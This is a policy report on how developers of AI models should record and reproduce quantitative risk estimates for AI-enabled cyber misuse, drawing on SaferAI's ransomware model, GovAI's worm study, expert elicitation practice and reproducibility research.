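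Developers should therefore record both the calculated total and the experts' direct estimates of the annual harm. They can ask each expert for a direct estimate before any of them sees the total. If most experts say about $400 million and the formula gives $160 million, the formula may lack something important, and the reviewer can ask the experts what it is.

A re-run can also help with this kind of error if the reviewer can change the inputs. A reviewer with the working files can raise the number of attempts from 8 to 16 and see the total pass the limit. OMB considered this a more important benefit of transparency than catching mistakes, because it lets outsiders judge how much a result "hinges on the specific analytic choices" behind it.

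### A requirement for each part

A standard could require the developer to trace every parameter and structural choice to a source, a person or a stated reason. It could then require a record complete enough for the following people to run the following tests.

| Part of the risk model | Test | Who must be able to perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, code and simulation | Re-run | An internal checker before the company approves the estimate; a contracted outside reviewer; the regulator on request |
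| Combining the experts' answers | Re-run from the individual answers, with names removed if necessary | The same three |
| Model evaluation scores | Re-run of the evaluation on the same version of the AI model | An outside evaluator with access to the AI model |
| Parameters from public sources | Re-derivation | Any qualified reader |
| Parameters from the developer's own data | Re-derivation under confidentiality | A contracted outside reviewer; the regulator on request |
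| Expert estimates that are key assumptions | Independent re-estimation, with the spread of both sets of answers | A second panel that the outside reviewer selects |
| Choice of scenarios, factors and links between parameters | Independent re-estimation of the total by another method | The outside reviewer or a team that the regulator appoints |

The internal checker appears only in the first two rows because those tests leave little room for opinion. An employee who runs the same code and gets a different total has found an error, just as an outsider would have. Deciding which insurance claims to exclude or which experts to ask involves more discretion, so someone outside the company should be able to repeat that work.

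The consequences should differ as well. If a re-run or re-derivation fails, the developer should correct the record or the estimate before relying on it. If a re-estimation gives a different answer, the developer should report both answers and explain the difference. If only one answer is below the limit, the developer shouldn't be allowed to settle the matter by citing its own.

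## Recording assumptions, data sources and expert estimates

A reviewer can re-derive a parameter only if the developer kept the parameter's sources and recorded how it used them. The record should follow the order of the work, from the choice of scenarios to the evaluation results.

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed public example. It models nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts covered only one of them, while an AI system imitated experts for all nine. In the scenario the human experts considered, a criminal group of about ten people encrypts the data of a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals a copy and demands a ransom. The team published its working notes for this scenario so that readers could challenge specific numbers. It advised against using the exact results for decisions.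 The notes contain several mistakes and gaps, which outsiders can find only because the notes are public.

### Scenarios

The total leaves out any attack that nobody modelled, so the record should start with how the developer chose its scenarios. SaferAI's team combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that had been common in the past, seemed realistic, differed enough from one another and gave AI a noticeable chance to help. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend using established categories for attackers, targets and methods, so that other teams can repeat the work.

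An outsider can't fully repeat the selection, because the study lists the nine combinations the team kept but only one example of those it rejected. That example is hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure, which they generally can't do today. AI might give them that ability, so judging realism by current attackers can exclude the scenarios in which AI would make the most difference. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for such attacks, because an attack that nobody attempts has a baseline of zero.

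Because the rule about AI's help limits a team to modeling attacks where it expects AI to matter, the team can't treat the average of its scenarios as typical of cybercrime.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, takes a narrower approach. It models a single scenario in which self-spreading malicious software wipes, encrypts or corrupts data. It provides a table of what the model includes and examples of what it leaves out, with reasons for many of the exclusions. For example, it excludes worms that only overload networks because victims would probably recover from them faster, and espionage because its harm is hard to express in dollars.

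A developer should record why it rejected each scenario, along with a rough upper limit on the scenario's harm and what would make the developer reconsider. Reactor operators already have to show that a hazard is small before they leave it out of their analysis.

### Assumptions

SaferAI's estimate of the number of attackers is a chain of assumptions. The team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, and that 40 percent of those groups attacked companies of the right size. It then assumed that 40 percent of the remaining 80 groups both encrypted and stole data, and that 29 percent of those broke in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about 9 groups, which the team rounded to 10.

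Each link in this chain needs its own entry. The table shows what a full entry for the second 40 percent could look like. The first four rows come from SaferAI's notes, and the last two are additions that a standard should require.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | 40 percent of the groups both encrypt the victim's data and steal a copy |
| Where it enters | The number of attackers, after the share that attack companies of this size |
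| Evidence | An article on the website Firewall Times, which reports a second form of extortion in 40.9 percent of attacks |
| Alternatives considered | 30 percent, from a survey of attacks that encrypted data; 83 to 96 percent, from security companies that count any theft of data |
| Effect on the result | At 80 percent, the number of groups doubles, and the baseline harm rises from about $100 million to about $200 million a year |
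| What would make it false | A representative sample of incidents in which the share is far from 40 percent, or a clear shift to theft without encryption |

Precise wording makes problems easier to see. Here, the source's percentage is a share of attacks, but SaferAI's team applied it to groups. The two shares are the same only if groups that steal data attack about as often as groups that don't.

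Some assumptions never appear as a number, so a developer can easily forget to record them. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that each step of an attack either fully succeeds or fails, and they list these assumptions in their limitations section. They also explain that they left out a factor for safeguards because recent reports suggested that determined attackers could get around them. A developer that does include such a factor should record the evidence for its value, because a low value can bring almost any estimate under the limit.

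Other assumptions can be hidden in the definition of a parameter. GovAI's risk model multiplies the capability of each class of attacker by its willingness, defined as the probability that at least one member of the class would launch a worm if able to. This probability depends on the size of the class. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of being willing, the probability is 40 percent for a class of 10 and over 99 percent for a class of 100. Two experts could therefore agree about attackers' motives but give very different answers because they assume different class sizes. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

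Listing what would make an assumption false is especially important in AI, because estimates go out of date quickly. GovAI asked experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the kind of powerful exploits that some computer worms need. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. A developer could name in advance the evaluation result that would require a new estimate.

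### Data sources

A developer should record the date of each source, keep an archived copy and list every step used to turn the published figure into the parameter. If the data come from a different setting, the developer should also explain why they apply. For its own data, such as customer logs, the developer should keep the query and the extract as well, because the logs will keep changing.

Parts of SaferAI's calculation are easy to check. Multiplying the probabilities for the steps of the attack gives a success rate of 6.4 percent, which matches the reported figure. At that rate, with 10 groups, 200 attempts per group and about $0.8 million of harm per success, the baseline is $102 million a year. This baseline is the product of the most likely values, not the result of the simulation.

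The inputs to that product are harder to confirm. In one place, the notes give the number of organisations that rent out ransomware as about 80. But the figure of 700 affiliates covers only eight of them, three with 150 affiliates each and five with 50, and the other 72 are left out without explanation. If those 72 averaged just ten affiliates each, the number of attackers and the baseline harm would both roughly double.

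The number of attempts has a bigger problem. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. To get 350, they took three or four successful attacks per person per year and assumed that 10 percent of attempts succeed. That gives about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a group of ten. But their own success rate is 6.4 percent, which would give about 550 a year for the group.

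The units are also unclear. Several of the sources count successes per affiliate, and the notes define an affiliate as the whole group. If the sources use the same definition, the 35 attempts are the total for the group, not the number per person. A reader could defend any figure from 35 to 550, which is wider than the team's range of 75 to 500. Writing the unit next to each number would probably have exposed the problem.

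The notes show each step in the ransom payment estimate. The team took an average payment of $106,000 from a 2025 survey and scaled it up to about $550,000, using the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. It then multiplied by 30 percent, the share of victims who pay, to get $165,000. A reader can see that this treats the $106,000 as a median and assumes that payments are as unevenly distributed as demands. But the notes date the earlier survey to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another, and an archived copy of the survey would settle which is right. The references typically give a web address and the date someone read the page, which isn't enough for pages that can change, such as the Wikipedia articles among them.

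A poor source can still be useful if the developer records what it is good for. Halstead and Righetti used a dataset of major cyber attacks compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which puts the damage from two early worms at $65 billion and $67 billion. They considered these figures far too high, and so did Johansmeyer. But they saw no reason to think that the exaggeration had changed over time, so they used the dataset as weak evidence that major worm attacks had become rarer. They linked to a spreadsheet with the data and cited a private message, with its date, as the source for one of the dataset's inclusion rules. Nobody else can look up a private message, so a developer that relies on one should keep a copy in the record.

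### Expert estimates

The record of an expert elicitation should begin with who was asked, including those who declined. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine accepted. GovAI invited 33 people. In its first wave, 13 forecasters with strong track records and 8 cybersecurity experts responded, but only 4 experts took part in the second. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, which Halstead and Righetti recognise as a possible source of bias. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study with a larger panel of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. A larger panel makes the result less sensitive to any one person's estimate, but it doesn't help if everyone comes from the same circle.

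A reviewer also needs the exact questions, because small changes in wording can change the answers. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. GovAI tested its wording in two trial rounds. It later changed the period in some questions from three months to twelve, so a reader who compared the two survey waves without knowing this could mistake the effect of the longer period for a change in respondents' views.

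The material experts see can influence their answers as much as the questions do. GovAI gave its respondents a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own estimates, to avoid anchoring the answers. Halstead and Righetti later concluded that they would rather share the full report next time, because respondents would be better informed and the reasons for any disagreement would be clearer. Either choice is defensible, but the record should include the briefing itself.

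SaferAI's experts made estimates before and after an online workshop. With a record of both rounds, readers could tell whether the discussion brought out new evidence or whether people moved towards the most confident speaker. The published study doesn't contain the individual numbers from either round, but Appendix C summarises the discussion of each parameter. On the number of attackers, for example, some experts expected AI to make little difference because they thought the main obstacle was getting ransomware makers to accept newcomers as partners, while others expected newcomers to manage without such a partnership.

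These summaries are useful, but they don't link arguments to estimates, so a reader can't tell whether the people who made a given argument estimated 12 attackers or 40. GovAI's respondents had no chance to revise their answers after a discussion. Halstead and Righetti suggest that a future version could show respondents each other's anonymised estimates and reasons.

Odd expert answers should stay in the record, with a note on what the team did about them. One of SaferAI's experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate no matter how difficult a task the AI model could complete. Murray and colleagues report both cases but not whether anyone asked the experts to explain.

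Different rules for combining the same expert answers can give different results. In the hypothetical $160 million example, suppose six of nine experts estimate 50 percent for each of the five steps and the other three estimate 70 percent.

- The median answer for each step is 50 percent, so the added harm is $160 million.
- Averaging the answers for each step gives about 57 percent, and the added harm is about $369 million.
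- Calculating the harm separately for each expert and then averaging the results gives about $510 million.

The harm is under the $300 million limit only if the median is used. SaferAI's rule resembles the last of these. Each run of its simulation draws every parameter from the distributions of one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's views together, so the result reflects it when one expert is pessimistic about every step. A developer should choose its rule before seeing the experts' answers and record when it chose.

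### Protecting experts without hiding disagreement

Experts may be reluctant to be named as the source of an estimate that could upset an employer, a client or a developer that funds their work. Publishing only the panel's average protects them, but in the example it would hide the fact that three experts gave answers that imply about $1.2 billion of added harm.

Pseudonyms avoid this problem if each expert keeps the same one throughout. "Expert 4" should label one person's answers on every parameter and in both rounds, with the reasons for each. A reviewer can then see whether the same three people gave all the high answers, and read why. If the pseudonyms changed with each question, the reviewer would see three high answers per step but couldn't tell whether they came from the same people, and couldn't re-run a rule like SaferAI's, which needs each expert's answers as a set.

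On a small panel, a job description can identify someone almost as easily as a name. The record can use broad categories, such as "works in industry, over ten years of experience". It should still disclose financial ties to the developer so that reviewers can check whether experts with such ties gave lower estimates. An expert's written reasons for an estimate can also identify them, for instance by mentioning an incident few people know about. The facilitator can paraphrase such passages and ask the expert to approve the new wording.

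Someone outside the modelling team should keep the list that matches names to pseudonyms. A contracted reviewer could then confirm that the experts exist and are qualified, without revealing who said what.

### AI systems as estimators

SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, too many to collect from human experts. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. For eight of the nine scenarios, all estimates of AI's effect come from these simulated experts.

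The record for an AI estimator should contain the exact version, the complete prompts, the settings and every output. Murray and colleagues name the AI model, outline the steps of the prompt and print the five character descriptions in Appendix D, but they don't include the full prompts or settings such as how much randomness was allowed in the answers. For the ransomware scenario, Appendix F gives results pooled over 100,000 samples but not each simulated expert's answers. An outsider can't re-run the simulated estimates without the code and prompts, which the team promised to publish "in the near future". It is unclear whether the team has done so.

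The character descriptions may help explain why the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were so conservative, up to 70 percent below the human experts'. The description of the network defence specialist includes a bias towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another describes its character as risk-averse. Anyone with the full prompts could remove those lines and see whether the estimates rose. The fifth description has the heading "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer, and a reader can't tell whether the mistake was also in the prompt.

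Recording the simulated experts' full outputs helps explain strange results. In two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI available at the time than with no AI. Murray and colleagues read the simulated experts' reasoning and found that it often described AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers. They also found that the simulated experts had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, even if the most likely value stays the same. So part of the apparent fall in risk probably came from how the AI model simulating the experts expressed uncertainty. A reader with only the final figures couldn't have known this.

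The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could do harder tasks, although the prompt said that it could do all the easier ones too. A developer can check for such contradictions automatically and record how many it finds. SaferAI had a human expert look for implausible values among the simulated estimates, but the study doesn't list the values the expert questioned or the changes the team made.

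Companies withdraw old AI models, and after that nobody can repeat the original queries. A reviewer can still use the saved outputs to re-run the later steps, such as fitting the distributions and combining the answers. Before the withdrawal, the developer should put the same questions to the replacement and record how far its answers differ. The developer should present these answers as new estimates, not as a repeat of the old ones. For key assumptions, the developer could also use an AI model with published weights, which it can archive and run again later.

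### Model evaluations

An evaluation score means little without the test conditions, so the record should name the version of the AI model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It should also describe how testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, for example through better prompts or extra training, because if they try too little, a capable model can look harmless.

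SaferAI's risk model assumes that the AI model completes a task on the first try, but the published results for one benchmark, BountyBench, allowed three attempts. Murray and colleagues note that using these results slightly overstates what the AI model could do. For the other benchmark, Cybench, Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 37 tasks because of technical problems, and the model solved about 20 of them (55 percent). SaferAI assumed that it would have failed the five untested tasks and lowered the score to 48 percent. Both choices are reasonable, and readers can undo them because the team recorded them.

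The team then converted the scores into a level of ability, using a crude rule that anyone can repeat. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best AI system it knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the team treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks.

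The human experts had considered only five of the tasks, so the team had to choose the hardest of those five that the system could do. The team chose a task that Appendix B ranks 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If 16th is right, the task was too hard, and the team should have chosen the one ranked 3rd. The human estimates for the AI of the time would then be for a much easier task and might be lower. The full list contains two tasks involving the same software, one ranked 13th and the other 16th, which probably explains the confusion. A unique label for each task would have prevented it.

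Sample transcripts let a reviewer check what the score measures. Transcripts of failures are at least as informative as those of successes, because an AI model gets the same zero whether it lacks the ability or its tools crashed. A developer should let the reviewer choose some of the transcripts or draw them at random, since it could otherwise select the most reassuring ones.

The record should also explain why a test is relevant to the parameter it informs. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), expressed the hope that evaluations would inform risk models more directly in future. For some parameters, evaluations are still far from doing so. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of technical security puzzles, to estimate how well AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom. The team conceded that Cybench was not ideal for this,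 and many of the human experts found it hard to generalise from the puzzles to negotiation. Developers should record such weaknesses too, so that a reviewer with limited time can check the least supported estimates first.

### Keeping the work manageable

Developers could reasonably object that all this would require too much paperwork. For SaferAI's ransomware scenario alone, each of the nine experts had to give 50 estimates with reasons, then repeat the process after the discussion, for a total of 900 answers. A developer may need a dozen scenarios.

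Much of this material takes little extra work to keep, because experts have to type their answers anyway and software can automatically save an AI estimator's prompts and outputs. Writing out the evidence, the alternatives and what would make each assumption false takes more time, so a standard should require that only for key assumptions. For the rest, a short entry with the value, unit, plausible range and source is enough.

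The developer then has to work out which assumptions are key, and testing them one at a time can mislead. In the invented example, raising a single step from 50 to 60 percent increases the added harm from $160 million to $208 million, still well under the limit, so by that test none of the five steps needs a full entry. But raising all five takes the estimate over the limit, and a change in one belief about how much AI helps attackers could easily raise them all. The developer should write one full entry for that belief and short entries for the five steps. This takes less work than five full entries and directs the reviewer to the belief that could push the estimate over the limit.

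A developer that wants to save time or avoid questions might classify too few assumptions as key. The ranges in the short entries help prevent this by letting a reviewer test other values and combinations. If a reasonable set of values takes the estimate over the limit, the developer should have to write the full entry before relying on the result.

These entries do not need to be polished. SaferAI described its notes as a working document not formatted for publication, but they were clear enough for an outsider to follow the calculation and find the missing 72 organisations.

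## Recording the calculation and running it again

A reader with SaferAI's notes can reproduce the team's baseline by multiplying the most likely values. The simulated result is harder to check because it also depends on the fitted distributions, the code and the random draws. Even a hand calculation can depend on an assumption missing from the list of parameters.

### An unrecorded assumption

Another invented example is smaller than the $160 million one. Twenty criminal groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, and each success causes $2 million of harm. An attack has two steps, and each step succeeds with probability 0.2. The limit is $20 million a year.

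If the steps are independent, both succeed in 4 percent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Four of the 100 attempts then succeed, and the expected harm is $8 million a year.

Now suppose that a fifth of the victims have neglected their security, and that both steps work against these victims and fail against everyone else. Each step still succeeds with probability 0.2, but the second always succeeds when the first does. Twenty attempts succeed instead of four, and the expected harm is $40 million, twice the limit. The parameters have the same values in both cases, so a reviewer couldn't tell from a complete list of them whether the developer had met the limit.

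The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that each step succeeds, and ρ the correlation between the steps, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Then:

probability that both succeed = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The harm reaches $20 million when this probability is 0.1, which takes a correlation of only 0.375. The second step then succeeds half the time after the first has worked. The developer needs evidence that the actual rate is lower than that, but it doesn't need to know the exact correlation.

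Whether multiplying is correct depends on what each number means. Murray and colleagues asked their experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had succeeded. If an expert answers 20 percent, multiplying is correct without assuming that the steps are independent. But if the 20 percent came from a test in which security staff tried only the second step, against all kinds of companies, multiplying would assume that companies where the first step succeeds are no more vulnerable to the second than other companies are. The record should state whether each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

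Dependence can also lower an estimate. Suppose an attacker can try both a fraudulent email and a software flaw, and each works 20 percent of the time. If the two are independent, at least one works in 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent of attacks. If both work against the same badly protected victims, the figure is 20 percent. A developer therefore can't defend independence as the cautious assumption without checking how the steps combine.

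A modeller's uncertainty about different parameters can also be related. Suppose the groups in the example attempt either 2 or 8 attacks a year, and either 2 or 6 percent of attacks succeed, with each value equally likely. The averages are still 5 attempts and a 4 percent success rate. If the two parameters are unrelated, the average harm is $8 million, and the worst case, $19.2 million, has a 25 percent chance. If the two higher values always occur together, the average harm rises to $10.4 million and the chance of the worst case doubles to 50 percent.

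Murray and colleagues describe two ways to build such a link into a simulation. The modeller can add a common cause, such as attackers' skill, that influences both parameters. If nobody can name the cause, the modeller can use a copula, a function that makes two parameters move together without changing the distribution of either. The team writes that it decided against "these more advanced methods" in its cyber example, but also that it handles shared causes by adding common factors. A reader would need the code to find out what the cyber simulations do.

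### What the record has to contain

The United States has a detailed rule on documenting calculations for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The Department of Energy has to show by simulation that the waste will stay sufficiently contained for 10,000 years. *Models and computer codes*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires it to supply the complete source code, instructions for running it, the hardware and software requirements, the units of every parameter, and the input and output files of a sample run. The department must also explain how the calculation handles correlated parameters, describe the plausible alternative models it seriously considered, and explain why it rejected them.

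The regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), may run its own simulations. If it asks for the files, working software and access to the necessary hardware, the department has 30 days to provide them. An AI developer should have the equivalent ready when it makes its decision, since the AI model could be in public use within 30 days.

For an AI risk model, the calculation record would need these items:

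| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Equations | Every formula, with units, including how alternative routes combine |
| Code | All scripts between the raw inputs and the reported figures, with instructions for running them |
| Software | The version of the operating system, the programming language and every package, or a saved copy of the whole environment |
| Fitted distributions | The type of distribution, its parameters, the data or answers behind it and the fitting method |
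| Random seed | The number that starts the sequence of random draws, and the generator that produces them |
| Samples | How many, and the sampling method |
| Experts | The rule for combining their answers, and any weights |
| Dependence | Which steps and parameters could move together, how the calculation treats them, and why |
| Intermediate results | In the example, 100 attempts, 20 that pass the first step and 4 that pass both |
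| Frozen version | A copy that nobody can alter, with the date, the decision it supported and the version of the AI model |

Intermediate results help a reviewer find the source of a disagreement. If the developer reports $8 million and the reviewer gets $40 million, but both count 20 attempts that pass the first step, the discrepancy must come from the second step.

The fitting method can change the result by more than half. For quantities such as harm per success, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its average is (a + 4m + b) / 6.

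Suppose an expert's best guess for the harm per successful attack is $2 million, and she is 80 percent confident that the true value lies between $1 million and $9 million. An analyst who treats the ends of her range as absolute limits gets an average of (1 + 8 + 9) / 6 = $3 million. SaferAI's method instead sets the limits so that 80 percent of the distribution falls inside her range. Here the limits are roughly $0 and $20 million, and the average is about $4.7 million. With four successful attacks a year, the same three answers give an expected harm of $12 million under the first method and almost $19 million under the second.

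The rule for combining experts' estimates can be just as easy to lose. Murray and colleagues describe taking a simple average of the simulated experts' estimates, but the simulation later in the same paper draws from one expert at a time. The record should therefore state which combination rule was used for each published figure.

Developers will keep improving a risk model after they have used it, so the record needs a frozen version. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer can use it to confirm that she has the version the company's executives relied on. If developers later correct an error, they should save the new version beside the old one and note whether the correction would have changed the decision.

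### How close the results must be

A reviewer who re-runs a simulation with the same seed and software should normally get the same result to the last reported digit. A difference suggests that a file has changed. A different seed changes the random draws and therefore the result, so a standard has to specify how large a difference the reviewer should accept.

Suppose the developer in the $8 million example replaces the fixed values with distributions and draws 10,000 samples. The average is $8 million, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the samples spread around the average, is $24 million. A 10 percent chance of $80 million and a 90 percent chance of nothing would give the same average and standard deviation.

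The average of a whole run varies much less than a single sample does. The typical size of its random error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples:

$24 million / √10,000 = $0.24 million

When a reviewer compares two runs, both have this error, so the typical difference between them is √2 times as large, about $0.34 million. In 95 percent of cases the difference will be less than 1.96 times that, or about $0.67 million.

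A second result of $8.5 million therefore passes. A result of $9.5 million needs explaining, because chance would produce such a large gap only about once in 100,000 pairs of runs. But even when nothing is wrong, one pair in twenty will differ by more than the tolerance, so a reviewer who gets $8.8 million should repeat the run with more samples before looking for a fault. A million samples would reduce the tolerance to about $0.07 million.

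The same reasoning works for probabilities. If 10 percent of 10,000 samples exceed some amount, the standard error of that share is 0.3 percentage points, and two runs should usually agree to within about 0.8 points.

Some reviewers use a fixed percentage instead. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large test of published research, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to count a result as approximately reproduced if it fell within 15 percent of the original. This rule is practical for hundreds of papers with different methods, but in the example it would accept $9.2 million, even though random sampling can hardly explain the difference.

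The tolerance also matters near the limit. A developer that reports $19.8 million after 10,000 samples could easily get more than $20 million with another seed. The rules for the New Mexico repository require at least 95 percent statistical confidence that the average result meets the limits, as EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 34* (2006) explains. An AI standard could copy this requirement, but it would cover only random sampling error, and a simulation can have the wrong parameters however many samples it uses.

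The Department of Energy used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's distribution into 100 equally likely bands and takes one value from each. This covers the whole range with fewer samples, but the simple formula for the standard error no longer applies. The department ran three separate sets of 100 samples, and a reviewer can compare such sets to see how much the result varies.

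### Rare, very large losses

The formula for the tolerance works poorly when much of the expected harm comes from very unlikely events. Adding a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $300 billion catastrophe to the example raises the expected harm to $23 million, an increase of $15 million that puts it over the limit.

About six runs in ten would contain no such catastrophe among their 10,000 samples. They would give an average of about $8 million and a standard deviation of about $24 million, as before. A run with one catastrophe would give an average of about $38 million. Two runs without a catastrophe would agree well within the tolerance, but both would be badly wrong. The reviewer couldn't tell this from their results, because she calculates the standard error from samples that don't contain the event.

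This could matter for actual AI risk models. When Murray and colleagues combined their human experts' estimates for ransomware, the average was above the middle half of the results, a sign that a few very high values had pulled it up. The team also thinks its method probably underestimates the total when extreme losses are possible, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

In the example, the developer can easily calculate the rare event's contribution separately by multiplying 1/20,000 by $300 billion. It then adds the resulting $15 million to the simulated average and records both parts. If a developer can't separate rare events this way, it should report how much of the average comes from the highest 1 percent of samples. If that share is large, the reviewer should ask for many more samples and not rely on the usual tolerance.

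### How often re-runs succeed

Researchers have tested many published calculations by trying to rerun them. The closest study to AI risk models is by Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*. They tried to reproduce eight health service simulations with public code, allowing up to 40 hours for each. They repaired code where necessary and could ask the original authors questions.

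They fully reproduced four of the eight. They spent 18 to 28 hours on each of the others and reproduced between 12.5 and 94.1 percent of the results. If they had allowed only minor repairs, one of the eight would have passed.

Most of the obstacles were mundane. In half the studies, the parameter values in the code differed from those in the article, often with a large effect on the results. Three studies had no random seed, so Heather and colleagues couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from chance or from a mistake. Six of the seven studies that compared several scenarios left out the code for doing so. An AI developer could make the same omission by archiving the baseline calculation without the version that includes AI.

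*The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* found an even lower success rate in a field whose authors write code for a living. This 2026 study tried to run 100 packages of material that accompanied research papers. Forty ran completely and 24 ran in part, but only 14 reproduced the published results. For 12 of the 40 that ran completely, the testers couldn't verify the results because instructions were missing or the output was unclear.

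Whether a result can be reproduced depends heavily on what its authors share, and a written description of a method seems to be a poor substitute for the code. In a study by Miske and colleagues of 600 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018, analysts could test 145. They precisely reproduced 75 percent of the papers for which they had both data and code. The rate fell to 43 percent when they had only the data and had to write new code from the paper's description, and to 11 percent when they also had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

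Reproduction rates are higher in economics and political science. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 85 percent of the claims tested could be reproduced. Journal rules may explain part of the gap, since Miske and colleagues found higher rates in journals that required authors to share data.

The results range from 14 to 85 percent, so nobody can predict the rate for AI risk models. The tests also cover only work whose authors had shared something. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found accessible code for just 12.2 percent of the prediction model studies it examined. A proprietary risk model that no outsider has tried to run could do worse than the published ones. But a frontier developer has professional programmers and can require them to prepare for a re-run from the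 start.

### The acceptance test

Before a developer relies on an estimate from its risk model, an analyst who did not build the model should reproduce the headline result from the record alone. This tests whether the record is complete enough for someone who has never used it.

EU insurers that use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements already face a reproducibility rule. Article 243, as set out in *General provisions* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, requires the results to be "capable of being reproduced" from the documentation and all of the inputs. It doesn't require insurers to have anyone try to reproduce them, but an AI standard should include that requirement.

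Much of the procedure comes from Heather and colleagues. At least two of them agreed in advance on which results to reproduce, and they kept a logbook of the time spent and every obstacle. In an AI developer's test, the company and the analyst would also agree, before the first run, on how much the results may differ. The analyst would install the software on a clean computer, run the code with the recorded seed, and run it again with a new seed.

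The analyst should write down every question before anyone answers it. A colleague may need only ten seconds to say which of two files contains the final success rates, but may have left by the time a regulator asks two years later. The developer should add each answer to the record, and the analyst should repeat the affected steps using only the amended record. A test that needed 30 answers can still end in a pass, but an outside reviewer can see from the log of questions where the record was weak.

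A time limit keeps the test from turning into a repair project. Two of the four fully reproduced health simulations took less than 4 hours and the other two took 12 to 15, excluding computing time. A limit of 40 hours for each risk model therefore looks generous. It is also short compared with the expert elicitation for one risk model, which Murray and colleagues say can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

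Developers might prefer to fill in a checklist because it takes less work than rerunning the calculation, but a good score is probably not a reason to skip the rerun. Heather and colleagues scored their eight studies against two reporting guidelines and a framework for sharing code, and found no relationship between the scores and how fully the results could be reproduced. One study that they reproduced completely met only 25 percent of the framework's essential criteria, the same share as the study with the worst result. Eight studies are too few to rule out a relationship.

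Code can pass the test and still contain errors. Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) quotes a 2024 abstract of the Brodeur study, which reported that over 85 percent of results were reproducible but about 25 percent of the studies contained coding errors. The analyst should therefore recalculate a few samples by hand from the written equations. In the $8 million example, this would expose a line of code that made the second step succeed automatically, even though the equations treat the steps as independent.

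### How common faults appear

*Manual edits.* In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's own report partly blamed a spreadsheet that calculated how much the responsible office could lose. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), a formula error made that figure too low. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the report's description of the process as manual and "error prone", with staff copying and pasting data without enough quality control.

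A manual edit usually appears in a re-run as a reported figure that no output file contains. Developers can largely prevent such edits by having the code produce every figure and table in the report. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet is harder to catch because every re-run repeats it, so the analyst has to compare the formula with the written equation.

If the software versions weren't recorded, the code may stop with an error message, or it may run under newer software and give a slightly different answer, which is harder to notice. If the recorded seed doesn't reproduce the recorded result, the analyst should check the software versions early. None of the eight health simulations came with a full list of versions. Heather and colleagues had trouble restoring old versions of the programming language R and its packages, so they used the latest ones and changed the code to fit.

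Online services can also change, as *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) notes. This is another reason to save an AI estimator's answers.

File mix-ups can be almost invisible in the results. In the Department of Energy's 2004 application for the New Mexico repository, two of the three sets of simulations used the wrong sampling files, so some inputs appeared more than once. EPA considered this error minor, but it made the sets less independent than they looked, so agreement between them was weaker evidence. The department had also run one part of the calculation 50 times instead of 100 and left another part out. EPA required a new assessment, even though the average release in the faulty one was about a tenth of the limit.

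If the fit to the experts' answers is undocumented, the code still runs and the total still matches, because the file already contains the finished distributions. The fault appears only when the analyst starts from the experts' answers and gets different distributions. In the earlier example, she might find an average harm of $4.7 million per success where the file has $3 million. The acceptance test should therefore begin with the raw answers.

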